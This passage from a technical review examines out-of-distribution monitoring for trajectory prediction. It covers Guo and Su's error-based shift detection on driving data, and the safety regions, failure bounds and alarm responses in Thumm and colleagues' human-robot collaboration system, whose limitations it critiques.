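*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) replaces the likelihood ratio with a comparison between pairs of successive errors and the pairs seen on familiar data, which requires no knowledge of the errors after the change. In tests on driving data, Guo and Su detected shifts after 8 steps when they knew the distribution of errors after the change, and after 12 when they did not. The false-alarm rate was about 3.5%, or one every 29 steps.

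The newer monitor reached an AUROC of 93% on highway traffic, 89% on mixed city traffic and 84% on dense city traffic. At the threshold used for comparison, its error rates were 24%, 31% and 39%. These are apparently the percentages of familiar cases that raise an alarm when the monitor catches 95% of shifted ones. Wang and colleagues use the reverse measure. The reported detection delay of 17.5 steps is also hard to reconcile with the description of the monitor as evaluating errors in separate blocks of 50, though a sliding window in the implementation could explain it.

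Both sets of results come from artificial shifts. In the 2026 tests, Guo and Su moved the observed paths by half a metre on average and by at most one metre, which raised the average forecast error by 148%. A monitor of forecast errors can detect such a large increase more easily than a small one.

### From camera to safety region

Thumm and colleagues built the most complete system for a person beside a robot, and it includes a response to novel inputs. A network locates each of the person's joints in images from two cameras and outputs a covariance for each position. Triangulation converts each pair of positions into a 3D point and carries their covariances over, so a joint that is hard to see gets a larger uncertainty. A second network takes the poses and covariances from the last two seconds (50 poses) and predicts those for the next 0.4 seconds (ten poses). Its training gives extra weight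 to cases where the position estimates were uncertain, such as when something hides a joint.

The system turns each predicted covariance C into a sphere, because the safety shield can check spheres for collisions quickly. With λ_max(C) as the largest variance in any direction, the radius is

$$r = \alpha\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)},$$

where conformal calibration sets α from the errors on held-out recordings, each divided by √λ_max(C). If the spread is 4 cm in one direction and 1 cm in the other two, the sphere has 16 times the volume of the ellipsoid it replaces. Calibration increased the median volume from 0.011 to 0.090 cubic metres, which means that it roughly doubled the radii.

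| Region | Median volume | 95th percentile of volume | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| Each region calibrated separately | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All regions of a forecast calibrated together | 0.41 m³ | 6.4 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Worst-case motion at 2 m/s | 0.69 m³ | 3.2 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

The separately calibrated regions are 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case ones, but their bound on dangerous failures is six times as high. Calibrating all regions together gives the lowest bound and a median volume 40% below the worst-case model's. However, the largest regions are then about twice as big.

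#### What the failure bound covers

The bound is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} \le N_h \cdot P(F) \cdot P(D\mid F).$$

N_h, the number of safety checks per hour, is 900,000. P(F) is the probability that at least one joint leaves its region, and P(D | F) is the probability that this leads to a contact the shield judged impossible. To estimate P(D | F), Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed forecasts 265 billion times at random positions around a simulated robot and counted four contacts. They state the result with 99.999% confidence.

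The confidence applies only to this simulated situation. The person is always within 10 metres of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, the bound for a worker who stayed in the path for the whole hour would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. All 436 failed forecasts come from one actor, and the tests included no movements faster than 2 m/s.

The bound is also only 5% below the limit of 10⁻⁶. Multiplying 900,000 by 1.3%, the published value of P(F), and by the upper limit that four contacts allow for P(D | F) reproduces the bound. If 1.3% is the observed share of failed forecasts rather than an upper limit, the calculation leaves out the sampling error in that share, and including it would probably push the bound above 10⁻⁶.

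Thumm and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient for certification. The relevant standard, ISO 13849-1, also requires a suitable control architecture, fault diagnosis and protection against common-cause failures. Their system has a single processing channel with no backup.

The test actor appears in neither the training nor the calibration recordings, so these figures measure how regions and whole tubes perform on a new person, though one doing the same kinds of activity. Single regions missed 1.6 times as often as permitted, and jointly calibrated tubes missed 4.6 times as often. One actor for calibration and one for the test are too few to show how typical these results are.

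#### Do errors outgrow the spread?

Thumm and colleagues state that errors in unseen situations tend to outgrow the predicted spread, but they give no measurement or citation for this, and their experiments don't test it. The engineering benchmark of Lawal and colleagues is consistent with the claim but contains no human motion.

To catch such cases, a monitor on each network uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to measure how strongly the output depends on combinations of weights that the training data barely constrain. The reasoning is similar to that behind SPARC's κ, but the monitor covers all layers. The image monitor reached an AUROC of 99.8% when the novel inputs were tiger pictures, and the motion monitor reached 98.6% on movements whose time steps were in random order. Both kinds of input look much less like the training data than a kneeling worker does.

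On the ordinary test data, filtering out flagged inputs removed only two of the 436 failed forecasts. The thresholds allowed alarms on about 10% of familiar inputs. If the filter rejected about that share, random rejection would have removed about 44 failures. The monitor may still work on novel movements, but it gave no useful warning of failure on familiar ones.

### What should the robot do after an alarm?

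The simplest response to an alarm is to widen the region by a fixed factor, but the alarm doesn't indicate how large that factor should be. If the robot doubles the radius when the error has grown fourfold, a three-dimensional region meant to contain the hand 95% of the time contains it only 42% of the time. To convert novelty scores into factors, an engineer would need novel movements with known outcomes, and future movements may follow a different pattern. Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use their scores.

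Thumm and colleagues' system reuses the last accepted forecast. If the monitor rejects an image, the system fills the gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new motion forecast only if the motion monitor raises no alarm and the last three poses came from accepted images. Otherwise it moves one step further along the old forecast. Without this rule, a single rejected image would block new forecasts for two seconds, until 50 clean poses had arrived.

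Compared with waiting for 50 clean poses, the rule reduced the share of moments without enough accepted images from 16.6% to 12.6%, while the average joint error rose by 1.9%. The small reduction suggests that rejected images come in long runs. Waiting for 50 clean poses instead of ten added only 2.5 percentage points to that share, which implies that the runs typically last several seconds. The stored forecast covers 0.4 seconds, so it can cover a brief gap but not one that long.

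An old forecast is fairly safe after a false alarm. If a region misses 0.01% of the time overall and alarms occur at 10% of moments, at most 0.1% of alarms can coincide with a miss, even if every miss occurs during an alarm. This bound holds only while the data resemble the calibration set. If the worker stumbled just after the last accepted forecast, the robot would avoid the place where the hand would have gone without the stumble. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the regions for reused forecasts, but they consider reused forecasts more likely to resemble the calibration data than forecasts from a rejected input.

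Switching to a worst-case model of motion requires only a reliable last position and a valid speed limit, not a forecast. If that position is 0.2 seconds old and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to brake, the ISO 13855 model gives a ball of radius one metre around it, enlarged by the error in the position itself. An arm working half a metre from the hand would violate that margin immediately, so switching to the worst-case model at close range means stopping the arm.

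Stopping is the safest response for an arm on a bench, provided it can brake in time. The shield helps because every path it approves ends in a standstill. However, it approved the last path using a region from before the alarm, so a novel movement could still bring the hand into the arm's way while the arm brakes. Detection also takes time. The whole system has a median processing time of 66 milliseconds, mostly for the two monitors, and a hand at 2 m/s moves 13 cm in that time. For a car in motorway traffic, a sudden stop can be dangerous in itself.

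The best response also depends on what is unfamiliar. Itkina and Kochenderfer divide their network's epistemic uncertainty among a vehicle's past behaviour, the road layout and the surrounding traffic. A planner could use this to slow down on an unfamiliar road, but keep more distance from a single vehicle that is moving strangely.

### Familiar inputs with unfamiliar outcomes

A detector that uses only the input cannot identify a change in what people do next. Feature density, the re-forecasting gradient and the weight-based monitor would all give a normal score to the worker who begins an ordinary reach and then pulls back from the arm.

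In driving data, Guo and Su similarly found that forecast errors moved between a low and a high regime while the number of road users, their speeds and the appearance of the map hardly changed. The high regime made up 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the dataset and the forecaster. These measures contain less information than the forecaster's full input, so a better detector might have found a sign of the change. Still, the results show that forecasts can become much worse while a scene looks the same to an engineer.

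A monitor of forecast errors can detect such a change only after errors have occurred. If workers now pull back from the arm regularly, the monitor will detect this after several reaches, and the engineer can then recalibrate. On the first of those reaches, the robot still has its old margin.
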